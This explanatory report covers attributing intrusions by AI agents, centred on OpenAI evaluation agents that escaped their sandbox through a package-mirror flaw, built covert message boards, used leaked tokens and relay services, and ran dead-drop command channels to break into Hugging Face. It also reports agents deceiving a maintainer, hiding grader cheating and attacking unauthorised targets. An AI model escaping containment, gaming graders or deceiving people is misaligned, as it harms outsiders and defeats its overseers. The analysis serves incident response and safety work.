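# Telling an AI evaluation that got loose from a cyberattack: how intrusions by autonomous agents are attributed

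## What an AI cyber evaluation is and what attribution has to settle

An AI cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests, usually before a model's release, and so does the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The results help them decide which safeguards the model needs. Attribution is an older practice that grew out of investigating break-ins. It means reaching a reasoned judgment, with a stated level of confidence, about who is responsible for an intrusion and what they intended.

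The two overlapped in 2026, when agents under test at all three organisations attacked systems that belonged to outsiders. In the best-known case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker that later proved to be an OpenAI evaluation. This was an agentic intrusion, meaning unauthorised access to a computer system in which an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps. The operator is the person or organisation that launched the agent and could have stopped it. Some operators have hostile aims, while others are running a test that has reached systems whose owners never agreed to it, which is called evaluation spillover.

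### How an evaluation runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a harness, the software that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, a task and a memory. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The evaluators place a target, a machine or program with a weakness, within the agent's reach. They hide a secret string, the flag, on the target where only a successful attacker could read it. The agent submits the flag and a scorer checks it. A transcript records the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results.

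*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 898 such tasks, each built on a real vulnerability. Of these, 520 concern ordinary programs and libraries such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 concern V8, the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers, and 193 concern the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. By default it does not receive the patch, which would reveal the cause. The triggering input often only crashes the program, and the agent has to turn it into an exploit that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have. The target runs in a separate container, and the agent can send it any number of inputs and ask a controller to reset it.

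In one run, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started with five lines of JavaScript that produced only a harmless error in the release version of V8. The agent reworked them until the engine read past the end of an object in memory, then extended that into the ability to read any address. It used what it found there to make the engine run a small privileged program that prints the flag. Then it sent the finished script to the target and received the flag in reply. Several standard defences were off for this run, and the same model failed when they were on.

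Wang and colleagues added a second stage to the scoring. After an agent captures the flag, another AI agent reads the transcript and decides whether the attack used the assigned vulnerability. With two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, but only 157 and 120 of those, respectively, counted as successes. In the rest, the agents had found another way in, most often through a stronger flaw near the assigned one. Occasionally an agent concluded that the assigned bug would not work and looked for another attack. Scores have risen since. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports 42.4% for it and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

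Leaving the assigned path is harmless while the agent stays inside the test environment, but it matters a good deal if the agent can get out, because it may find useful help outside. The environment generates each flag dynamically, so the agent can't look one up, but it could still get the flag by using a ready-made exploit copied from elsewhere.

Evaluators also switch off the classifiers that developers normally add to the public versions of these models. Classifiers are filters that monitor a model's traffic and block hacking. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent had used a single tool, and the remaining attempts never got beyond reconnaissance. Because a test with the filters on shows almost nothing about the model itself, the main experiments ran under special access programmes at OpenAI and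 Anthropic that disable the filters for approved research. Models can still refuse tasks because of their training, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 on safety grounds. But if such a run gets loose, the victim faces an agent with fewer restraints than any that an ordinary customer can buy.

### Three ways out of the test

Isolating agents completely is awkward because their work requires things from outside, especially software packages. OpenAI's containers had no direct internet access and instead fetched packages from an internal mirror, a company-run copy of the public registries hosted on Artifactory. OpenAI (2026) described this arrangement as highly isolated in its first public statement on the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents found a previously unknown flaw in the mirror and used it to reach the public internet. This is an escaped evaluation because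 the isolation was working until the agents broke it.

Agents given ordinary tasks have also tried this. The same report describes a training run in May 2026 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it could not open. It tried to make the mirror fetch them and failed. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an OpenAI agent that spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so it could post a code contribution publicly on GitHub, although its instructions were to report only on Slack.

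In a misconfigured evaluation, the operator wrongly believes that the model is isolated, so the model can reach outside systems without breaking any containment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises in which the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that had built the exercises. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

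AISI tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that imitate real ones. Its evaluators wanted to see what a model can do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, so they deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and used no cyber classifiers, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). A test with this kind of access is a live-internet run. The report states that no agent escaped its sandbox; the agents acted against real people and organisations through the internet connection AISI had allowed.

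IST points out that the same conditions enabled the incidents at all three organisations: some classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some path to the internet. The incidents differ in how that path came about, and the operator holds most of the evidence for this, in network settings and transcripts. A victim's logs record requests arriving from the internet but seldom show whether the sender had to break out of a restricted environment first. This matters a great deal for blame, because breaking out reflects on the agent's conduct in a way that using a connection left open does not.

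### The explanations a victim has to choose between

Someone who finds an AI agent in a company's systems therefore has more candidates to consider than rival gangs and foreign services.

| Explanation | Did the operator mean the agent to enter this system? |
|---|---|
| Hostile operator | Yes, or any system as useful as this one |
| Escaped evaluation | No; the operator had working isolation and the agent broke it |
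| Misconfigured evaluation | No; the operator believed the agent was offline |
| Live-internet run | No; the operator allowed the internet, but not this target |
| Authorised penetration test | Yes, with the owner's permission |
| Customer's agent that exceeded its task | No; the operator had given it some other job |

A penetration test is a break-in that a system's owner orders to find weaknesses before an attacker does. AI agents now do this commercially. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* mentions Xbow, whose agents probe clients' systems with permission. A phone call to the right person can usually establish whether a break-in was authorized, but that person may be hard to find if a subsidiary or hosting customer gave the permission and the parent company or host is reading the logs.

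The customer's agent is harder to rule out. In this case, an ordinary user has given an agent a legitimate task, and the agent has gone through someone else's system to finish it. Xbow told Axios that it once forgot to switch on its guardrails in a laboratory test. Its agent got into a machine, took the login details it found there, and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace and cloud accounts. OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test was designed to elicit this behaviour, so the figures don't measure how often agents do this in ordinary use. They do show that this explanation is possible, and that its likelihood varies a great deal from one model to the next.

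### Four questions inside one word

When an AI agent carries out an intrusion, "who did it?" becomes four questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others. With a human burglar it is close to a single question, because the person who forced the window generally wanted what was inside.

The easiest question to settle is which machines and accounts acted. Investigators can answer it from the network addresses, login names and access tokens in the logs. But these may belong to uninvolved people whose passwords were exposed on the internet.

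The next question is who operated the agent. Recognising the tool does not settle this, because a criminal can also use a research harness. In its first notice, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Hugging Face identified an "agentic security-research harness" but could not name the model or the company running the agent. Records from cloud providers and AI companies, or an admission, are firmer evidence.

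The operator's intent is a separate question. The task prompt, the network configuration and the operator's conduct after learning of the intrusion are all evidence of it, and the victim has none of these at first. In AISI's case, the evaluators had set a puzzle on a simulated network, but one agent invented several online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. Nobody at AISI had asked the agent to deceive anyone.

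The remaining question is what the agent was pursuing. The transcript is the best evidence for this, but it has limits. Anthropic first explained its incidents by saying that its model, Claude, had mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation, as Claude's written reasoning repeatedly stated. The company weakened that claim after re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. It found that making it plainer to one model that its surroundings were real did little to change its behaviour, short of unambiguous proof. Anthropic now describes recklessness and reasoning biased towards carrying on. The evidence still strongly supported the narrower finding that the agents were working on the exercise they had been given, and there was no sign of any other goal. An investigation can therefore establish what task an agent was working on without establishing what, if anything, it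 believed.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A freight company in Antwerp finds that someone has logged in to its file server with a driver's password and copied a folder named "keys". The connection came from a cloud server rented in the name of a student in Lisbon. Neither the driver nor the student was involved, beyond losing control of a password. The agent that used both passwords belongs to a testing firm in Toronto, which had told it to rob an imaginary freight company on what the firm believed was a closed network. The firm meant to measure what the agent could do, and the agent was trying to capture a flag. If the operator were instead a thief who wanted the Antwerp company's keys, and who overcame the agent's reluctance by telling it that this was a capture-the-flag exercise, the logs in Antwerp could be identical. The agent would still be trying to capture a flag,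 but its operator would be using it to steal.

### Established methods and the adversary they assume

Investigators do not start from nothing. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, a technical report for the US Department of Defense, break every intrusion into events, each of which has four core features. An adversary uses a capability (tools and techniques) over some infrastructure (addresses, domains, accounts) against a victim. Formally an event is a list in which every feature carries its own confidence value:

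E = ⟨(adversary, c₁), (capability, c₂), (infrastructure, c₃), (victim, c₄), …⟩

The remaining entries record the start and end times, the phase of the attack, its result and direction, the general method, and the resources it required. An analyst fills in what the evidence supports and looks for the rest. The adversary entry is usually empty when the intrusion is discovered.

The diamond is formed by drawing the four core features as corners and joining those that lead to one another. The basic version has five lines, none of which runs directly from victim to adversary, so the analyst has to go through the tools or the infrastructure. For example, a piece of malware leads to the server that controls it, the server to a registration record, and the record perhaps to a person. Caltagirone and colleagues warn that much of what the victim sees belongs to intermediaries, who may be involved knowingly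 or not, and hides the real origin. The student's cloud server in the Antwerp case would be infrastructure of this sort. The model is still used, for example in the security company Trend Micro's recent *Threat Attribution Framework*.

The capability, infrastructure and victim entries don't depend on the intruder being human, but the adversary entry is a problem, as three of the model's axioms show. In the first, every event has an adversary "taking a step towards an intended goal." The second describes adversaries as people and organisations that seek to compromise systems to further their intent and satisfy their needs. Under the sixth, a relationship always exists between adversary and victim, which the accompanying text explains in economic terms. The victim unwittingly supplies a product, such as money, secrets or computing power, and the adversary consumes it.

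In an escaped evaluation, the adversary could be the agent or the company running the test. If it is the agent, the first axiom holds because the agent has a goal, but the agent has no social or political needs. If it is the company, it did not want to compromise anyone and gains nothing from what the agent takes. A copied solution even spoils the company's measurement. Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish the adversary operator, the hacker who conducts the intrusion, from the adversary customer, who stands to benefit from it. This distinction is useful for hired hackers and nearly fits an escaped evaluation, except that the operator is software and there may be no customer.

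*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three layers. The technical layer covers how the intrusion happened, the operational layer covers its overall architecture and the attacker's profile, and the strategic layer covers who was responsible, why, and what response is appropriate. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical layer to the strategic one, because forensic traces can establish how an intruder got in, but investigators have to infer a motive by forming and testing hypotheses. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources an investigation can draw on its "aperture", and argue that a wide aperture matters most at the strategic layer. They give the example of Moonlight Maze, a set of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators tied it to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after adding intercepted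 communications, human sources and overhead images of buildings to the digital evidence.

For a runaway test, the source most worth adding is instead the operator's own transcripts, which an intelligence service has no special advantage in getting. The layers still apply, but the clues that are supposed to lead an analyst from one layer to the next depend on the attackers being people who sleep, have a native language and want what they take. Rid and Buchanan describe a US indictment of Chinese military officers whose malware requested instructions only during working hours in Shanghai, with a pause for lunch. They recount how a researcher traced the nickname "cpyy" to a man's photo album and from there to a military building. They also look at language mistakes in messages and at the choice of target, since stolen card numbers suggest criminals and stolen product designs suggest a competitor.

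According to Rid and Buchanan, repeated attacks on a target that is already compromised may point to a large organisation with confused lines of command. But evaluators run the same exercise many times, and each run starts afresh. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs attacked the same company. An investigator using Rid and Buchanan's inference could have mistaken one test with a faulty network setting for a large, badly managed espionage unit.

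The strategic layer also groups "who" and "why" together, which is reasonable when the same people are behind both. With an agent, the answer to "who" is the operator, but the answer to "why" depends partly on the operator and partly on the task as the agent carried it out.

Analysts commonly grade a judgment as low, moderate or high confidence, according to the quality of the evidence behind it. In the Diamond Model, Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately leave the scale undefined but insist on a separate value for each feature. The four questions are also better graded separately, because an investigator might have high confidence about the accounts, moderate confidence about the operator and hardly any about intention, and a single grade for the attribution would hide those differences. Putting a number on a weak judgment doesn't make it stronger, and Rid and Buchanan caution that the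 Diamond Model's mathematical notation may suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

The remaining tool is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, devised to counter the habit of settling on one explanation and then collecting support for it. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. Even striking evidence doesn't help the analyst choose if it fits every explanation. Thousands of commands at machine speed, for example, fit all six explanations in the table.

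Nothing in Heuer's procedure requires a human adversary, but the people who list the hypotheses may assume one. Rid and Buchanan warn that investigators lean towards the findings they expect. If investigators list only foreign services and criminal gangs, they will conclude that one of these was responsible. Adding "somebody's test" to the list is easy. Checking it is harder, because the records that would confirm it belong to an operator who may not know there is anything to report. For example, one of Anthropic's evaluations broke into outside systems in January 2026, and the company found out in August.

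## Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026: how an unknown attacker was traced to a test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the machines behind the live service, on 11 July 2026, but OpenAI did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July. In the meantime, Hugging Face had a long record of the intruder's commands but did not know who was behind the intrusion. OpenAI did not know that its records of the agents' runs contained an attack on another company.

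The dates below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's 16 July notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | | Agents in an ExploitGym run take administrator rights over Artifactory. An alert leads responders to the run, which continues. |
| 5–7 July | | Responders find the compromise, rebuild Artifactory and restart the cyber evaluations. |
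| 8–10 July | | Agents reach the internet again and find leaked Hugging Face access tokens. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into production systems. Staff detect and remove them. | The evaluations continue. |
| 16 July | Publishes its notice about an unknown attacker. | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected. |
| 19 July | | An alert about a different attack leads staff to stop the ExploitGym runs. |
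| 20 July | Confirms that both companies hold the same evidence. | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes contact. |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible. |

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a group of related signals exposed the break-in. The company says it detected the intruder in the week of Monday 13 July, after the intruder had spent a weekend moving through several internal systems. Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload, and the intruder got in with one that made a server disclose its secrets. A second technique then made servers run the intruder's commands.

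Staff closed these paths, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials so that the old ones stopped working. The last action Hugging Face later recovered dates from 14:14 on 13 July, nearly 58 hours after the first server leaked its secrets. The company changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

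The test's setup may have helped the defenders. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk. They found that many runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified, and that activity against Hugging Face then dropped significantly. A defender at Hugging Face could easily have mistaken this for an intruder backing off.

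The notice described autonomous agents, apparently running on a security-research harness, that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Their command and control (C2), the channel an intruder uses to send orders to compromised machines and get results back, ran on public services and kept moving between them. The company had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

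All of this was correct, but it mostly concerned how the intrusion worked. Hugging Face could not identify the model. It considered two possibilities, a hosted model that someone had jailbroken, meaning tricked out of its safeguards, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both assume an outsider using somebody else's model. Hugging Face did not list the true explanation, which was that a developer was testing its own unreleased model with its refusals reduced.

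After OpenAI had come forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote in a post that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes the post. The notice doesn't mention this suspicion, but Delangue's recollection could still be accurate, since a company would hesitate to publish a hunch about its customers and competitors. The agent's sophistication is evidence about who made the model but only weak evidence about who was running it, because a criminal with a stolen account at a frontier lab could have an agent nearly as good.

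### Forensic work that hosted models refused

The intruder's action log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze it to rebuild the timeline, extract indicators (traces that help link activity to a source), list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried frontier models through their developers' commercial interfaces. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and C2 material, because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a recently released Chinese open-weight model, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company ran the model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually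 have taken days. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from passing to another company.

The agents had encrypted many of their payloads and split them into chunks. Hugging Face deciphered most of these payloads with open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces this account from the summary of Hugging Face's longer technical timeline.

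The attacking agents worked without classifiers, while similar filters stopped Hugging Face from studying the attack. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders in this situation need access to near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A filter that let through anyone who claimed to be an incident responder would also let through attackers, so the practical answers are to verify defenders in advance or, as Hugging Face recommends, to have a local model ready. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which places fewer restrictions on approved defenders, but only after the incident.

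Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost to the refusals, so it is hard to tell whether they delayed the attribution. It also did not name the providers. If OpenAI was one of them, its filters blocked a record of its own agents' work several days before its staff started looking for one. But the filters only screened for dangerous requests and were not designed to identify the source of an attack.

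### How the relays hid the origin

Investigators normally start with the address an attack came from, which in this case belonged to Modal, a company that rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers had put a service online that let anyone run code in its sandboxes without logging in. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, quoted by Willison, said the agents had used this service and Modal's own platform was not compromised. By 9 July the agents had full control of the customer's container, and they used it as their base for the rest of the campaign.

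Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported, and OpenAI later confirmed, that the customer's service was an application of CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym benchmark. This made the trail unusually misleading, because anyone who followed it from Hugging Face to Modal and on to the customer would have arrived at people who study AI hacking and run software for testing AI agents. Those people would have fitted Hugging Face's description of a security-research harness very well, but they had nothing to do with the intrusion. Hugging Face stated in its later timeline that the benchmark's maintainers had played no part in running OpenAI's evaluation.

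There were more relays between OpenAI and Modal. The agents got out by making Artifactory send requests for them, a technique called server-side request forgery. The receiving site sees the server's address instead of the agent's. Other requests went through a public service that takes screenshots of websites. An agent would write a small web page containing a program, pack the whole page into a very long link, and submit the link to the service. The service's browser ran the program, which fetched the data the agent wanted and displayed it on the page. The agent then read the data off the returned screenshot. In one case, an agent queried Hugging Face this way, and Hugging Face would have seen a request from the screenshot company.

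After taking control of servers inside Hugging Face, the agents sent them commands through a public Hugging Face dataset, never directly. A script on each server checked the dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there. A public page where an intruder and compromised machines leave messages for each other is called a dead drop. HiddenLayer, a security company that later analysed the intrusion, found that the agents also stored their tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories. Anyone watching the network would have seen Hugging Face's servers exchanging data with the company's own website, as they do all day.

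The account names did not help identify the attacker either. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. All 14 belonged to ordinary users who had exposed them by accident. Late on 12 July the agents connected the Modal container to Hugging Face's VPN, the private network for its staff, so their traffic entered by the same route as an employee's. In late July OpenAI reported that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two.

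The agents needed this many relays because their sandbox had no direct way out, and any concealment was largely a side effect. OpenAI did find that they tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader, but it found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. People who set up this many relays usually want to avoid being traced. A victim can't tell from its network logs why the relays were used, so long chains of them fit a runaway test about as well as they fit a careful criminal.

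The relay on Modal was also the source of Hugging Face's best evidence. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container. They matched these with their own records and eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The first notice had mentioned more than 17,000 events, so it probably drew on much the same material. Hugging Face could read the intruder's commands four days before anyone told it whose agents had issued them.

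### The warnings at OpenAI

The events at OpenAI began in May, during training runs unrelated to hacking. On 12 May an agent could not finish its task because a protein database file was missing. It guessed that an agent in another environment might have the file and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, and Artifactory became a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a vulnerability, because OpenAI had given them all the same login for downloading software packages.

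Hugging Face became involved the next day, when another agent that needed the same file searched the site with a token a user had exposed. That agent's run was allowed to use the web. On 26 May, agents made Artifactory fetch material from the internet for the first time. Other agents used leaked tokens that day to create a repository and set up a small relay on Hugging Face. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and saw some forbidden internet access.

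The May activity may have gone further than OpenAI described. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them from 13 May to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, says that he and others who reviewed the evidence took this for an attempt to map Hugging Face's network, but found no sign that it had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but its own report describes only a search for a file.

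OpenAI and the researchers agree that they have no evidence linking this probing to the July intrusion. The runs were separate, but OpenAI trained the model that led the July attack while the message board and the route to the internet were both available, and it believes the training reinforced the habit of using improvised channels. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the start of that training at 11 June, about a month after the first note. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the behaviour in May could have prevented the July intrusion. Nobody can prove this, but OpenAI's account of the training makes it fairly plausible.

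The clearest warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a port sweep inside the research network. Something was checking one machine after another for services that would respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. OpenAI's staff had therefore correctly attributed an attack by their own agents two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, and they kept them for another week.

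On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Responders investigating the next day found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with plugins that let the agents run commands on the server. They took the system offline, kept a copy of its storage, withdrew the shared login and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the public internet again.

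OpenAI says that, at this point, the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant. Yet both the team in May and the responders of 27 June had identified it. The people who decided on the restart treated the problem as a software fault and repaired it. The agents looked for another fault, and within a day they rebuilt the message board by writing messages into folder names. Sabin (2026) concludes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

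The scale made the agents harder to watch. Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym experiments launched on 8 July involved tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of these found the new message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended the automated monitoring of its agents' written reasoning, and it says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But staff would also have had to act on the alert. In June the responders received an alert, understood it correctly and left the run going. OpenAI has addressed that failure more directly with a new rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

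### From a customer's enquiry to a shared incident

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from the notice that Hugging Face published on Thursday 16 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer and possible victim to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's report mentions no check of its own evaluations in the two days that followed, although the notice described agents on a research harness and OpenAI had recently caught such agents breaking into its own systems. The connection is easier to see in hindsight. Many groups run such harnesses, and the people who read the notice may never have heard about the June break-ins.

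An alert about attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure led to the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. At 12:03 on 19 July, six days after that intrusion had ended, a monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to OpenAI's identity systems, which control who may access what. Some of the attacking agents belonged to a different unreleased model and had found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, but they had no reason yet to connect it to Hugging Face.

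Responders then traced the stolen key, which had left OpenAI's network through a file on an outside storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They linked the file to a single account, which the agents had used as a staging area from 9 to 13 July. The account belonged to an uninvolved user whose login had appeared in a public archive of leaked text. OpenAI preserved the account's files, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among them.

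OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion, and that it had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation. Willison, whose timeline is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, writes that OpenAI realised from this conversation that the two companies were looking at the same incident.

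**The credentials.** Access tokens and keys are typically long random strings, so two companies don't end up with the same ones by coincidence. These two were stronger evidence because Hugging Face had established that an attacker had taken them. If Hugging Face had only replaced them, the match would have meant less, since it was also replacing credentials as a precaution. On their own, the credentials would have shown that the staging account held material stolen in the break-in, but not who stole it. The agents had left stolen material in public places, where a stranger could have picked it up, and some of the tokens they used were already public. OpenAI concluded from this match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

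The hostname was the only one of the three matches that pointed to a particular company. It belonged to a server in OpenAI's research environment, and its presence in Hugging Face's evidence suggested that the server had played some part in the attack. But OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face, so its servers could have had ordinary reasons to connect. An intruder could also have broken into OpenAI first and used its server as a relay, or planted the name to mislead investigators. The hostname alone would have been reason to contact OpenAI, but not enough to accuse it.

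OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face first noticed the hostname. If it was before the 16 July notice, a call that week could have settled the matter several days sooner. Hugging Face might well have taken OpenAI for another victim, as OpenAI did.

Both investigations found the same staging account on a storage service. This was strong evidence of shared infrastructure, and it linked the attack on Artifactory to the attack on Hugging Face. The account's login was public, so two unrelated intruders could have been using it at the same time, though that would be quite a coincidence. Investigators could not identify the intruder from the account because its owner was an innocent third party.

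The three matches together made it very likely that there was only one incident. They left one other explanation possible, that an outsider had broken into OpenAI's Artifactory and gone on from there to attack Hugging Face. Such an attacker would have left the same credentials in the same account and the same hostname in Hugging Face's evidence. OpenAI's records of its own runs ruled this out, because they showed that the commands came from agents it had launched to solve tasks it had set.

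OpenAI's stated confidence rose quickly. It describes its judgment on 20 July as "likely related", and in its announcement on 21 July it wrote that it knew its models were responsible. After about a day of joint work, Delangue said Hugging Face strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

In August, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators and received more than a thousand transcripts, which showed agents finding the Hugging Face credentials, sharing them and planning the attack together. Their main conclusion about motive was that the agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This differs somewhat from OpenAI's account of stolen solutions, but both versions place the attack inside the test. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could redact the published text, although the investigators say it removed nothing important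 beyond what they noted. They did not examine how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. The account of 17 to 20 July therefore still comes mainly from the two companies, and its best support is Hugging Face's confirmation of the matches.

### Who found out first

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally." The sentence follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so most readers would have taken it to mean that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. In the next paragraph, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun its forensic work before the two teams made contact.

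Four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gave a different account. According to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. Its staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were.

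OpenAI's own technical report later confirmed most of this. The alert on 19 July fell on the weekend that Reuters described and explains why OpenAI searched its logs, a point Reuters had left open. Hugging Face's notice mentioned a report to law enforcement on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. An unnamed source told Reuters that the agency was the FBI. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation.

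The accounts still differ on when the companies first communicated about the intrusion. Reuters' sources, including Wolf, said it was on or around 20 July, whereas OpenAI says it wrote or called on 17 July. Both accounts could be right if the people investigating the break-in did not count a customer's enquiry about its data.

OpenAI's claim to have discovered the activity internally is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Its own tool flagged a later attack on its own systems, and only Hugging Face's answer showed that the two incidents were one. Some coverage gave OpenAI too little credit. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, wrote that OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement", which gets the order of events right but can suggest that the FBI led OpenAI to it. Nothing in the Reuters report or OpenAI's account suggests that. OpenAI would probably have found the Hugging Face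 credentials in the staging account even if Hugging Face had published nothing, though it might have taken longer to understand what they meant.

OpenAI has not always found such activity before outsiders did. Agents from its tests also attacked RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that OpenAI's employees realised its AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had discovered the activity.

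## What the traces left at Hugging Face showed about purpose and author

Even if OpenAI had kept quiet on 21 July, Hugging Face would have had a fuller record of the break-in than most victims get, and outsiders later found large parts of the same material in public places. A careful reader of that material could have suspected that the intruder was taking a test. Working out whose test it was would have been harder, even though OpenAI's name appeared in some of the files.

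### How Hugging Face rebuilt the intrusion

The main forensic account is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's announcement. Its summary, which Schneier quotes, groups the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters, starting at 02:28 on 9 July. A companion replay, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact number of actions as 17,613. The daily counts below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the account by the IT company noze.

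| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from OpenAI's sandbox, setting up C2 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Break-in and spread through Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

The first two days account for 28% of all the actions and came before any Hugging Face server had leaked its secrets, so the company's own systems could have recorded few of them. Hugging Face knows about these actions from logs it took from the agents' base at Modal, which contained both the agents' commands and their submissions to the evaluation. Much of the campaign appears both in these logs, which the intruder wrote, and in Hugging Face's own records.

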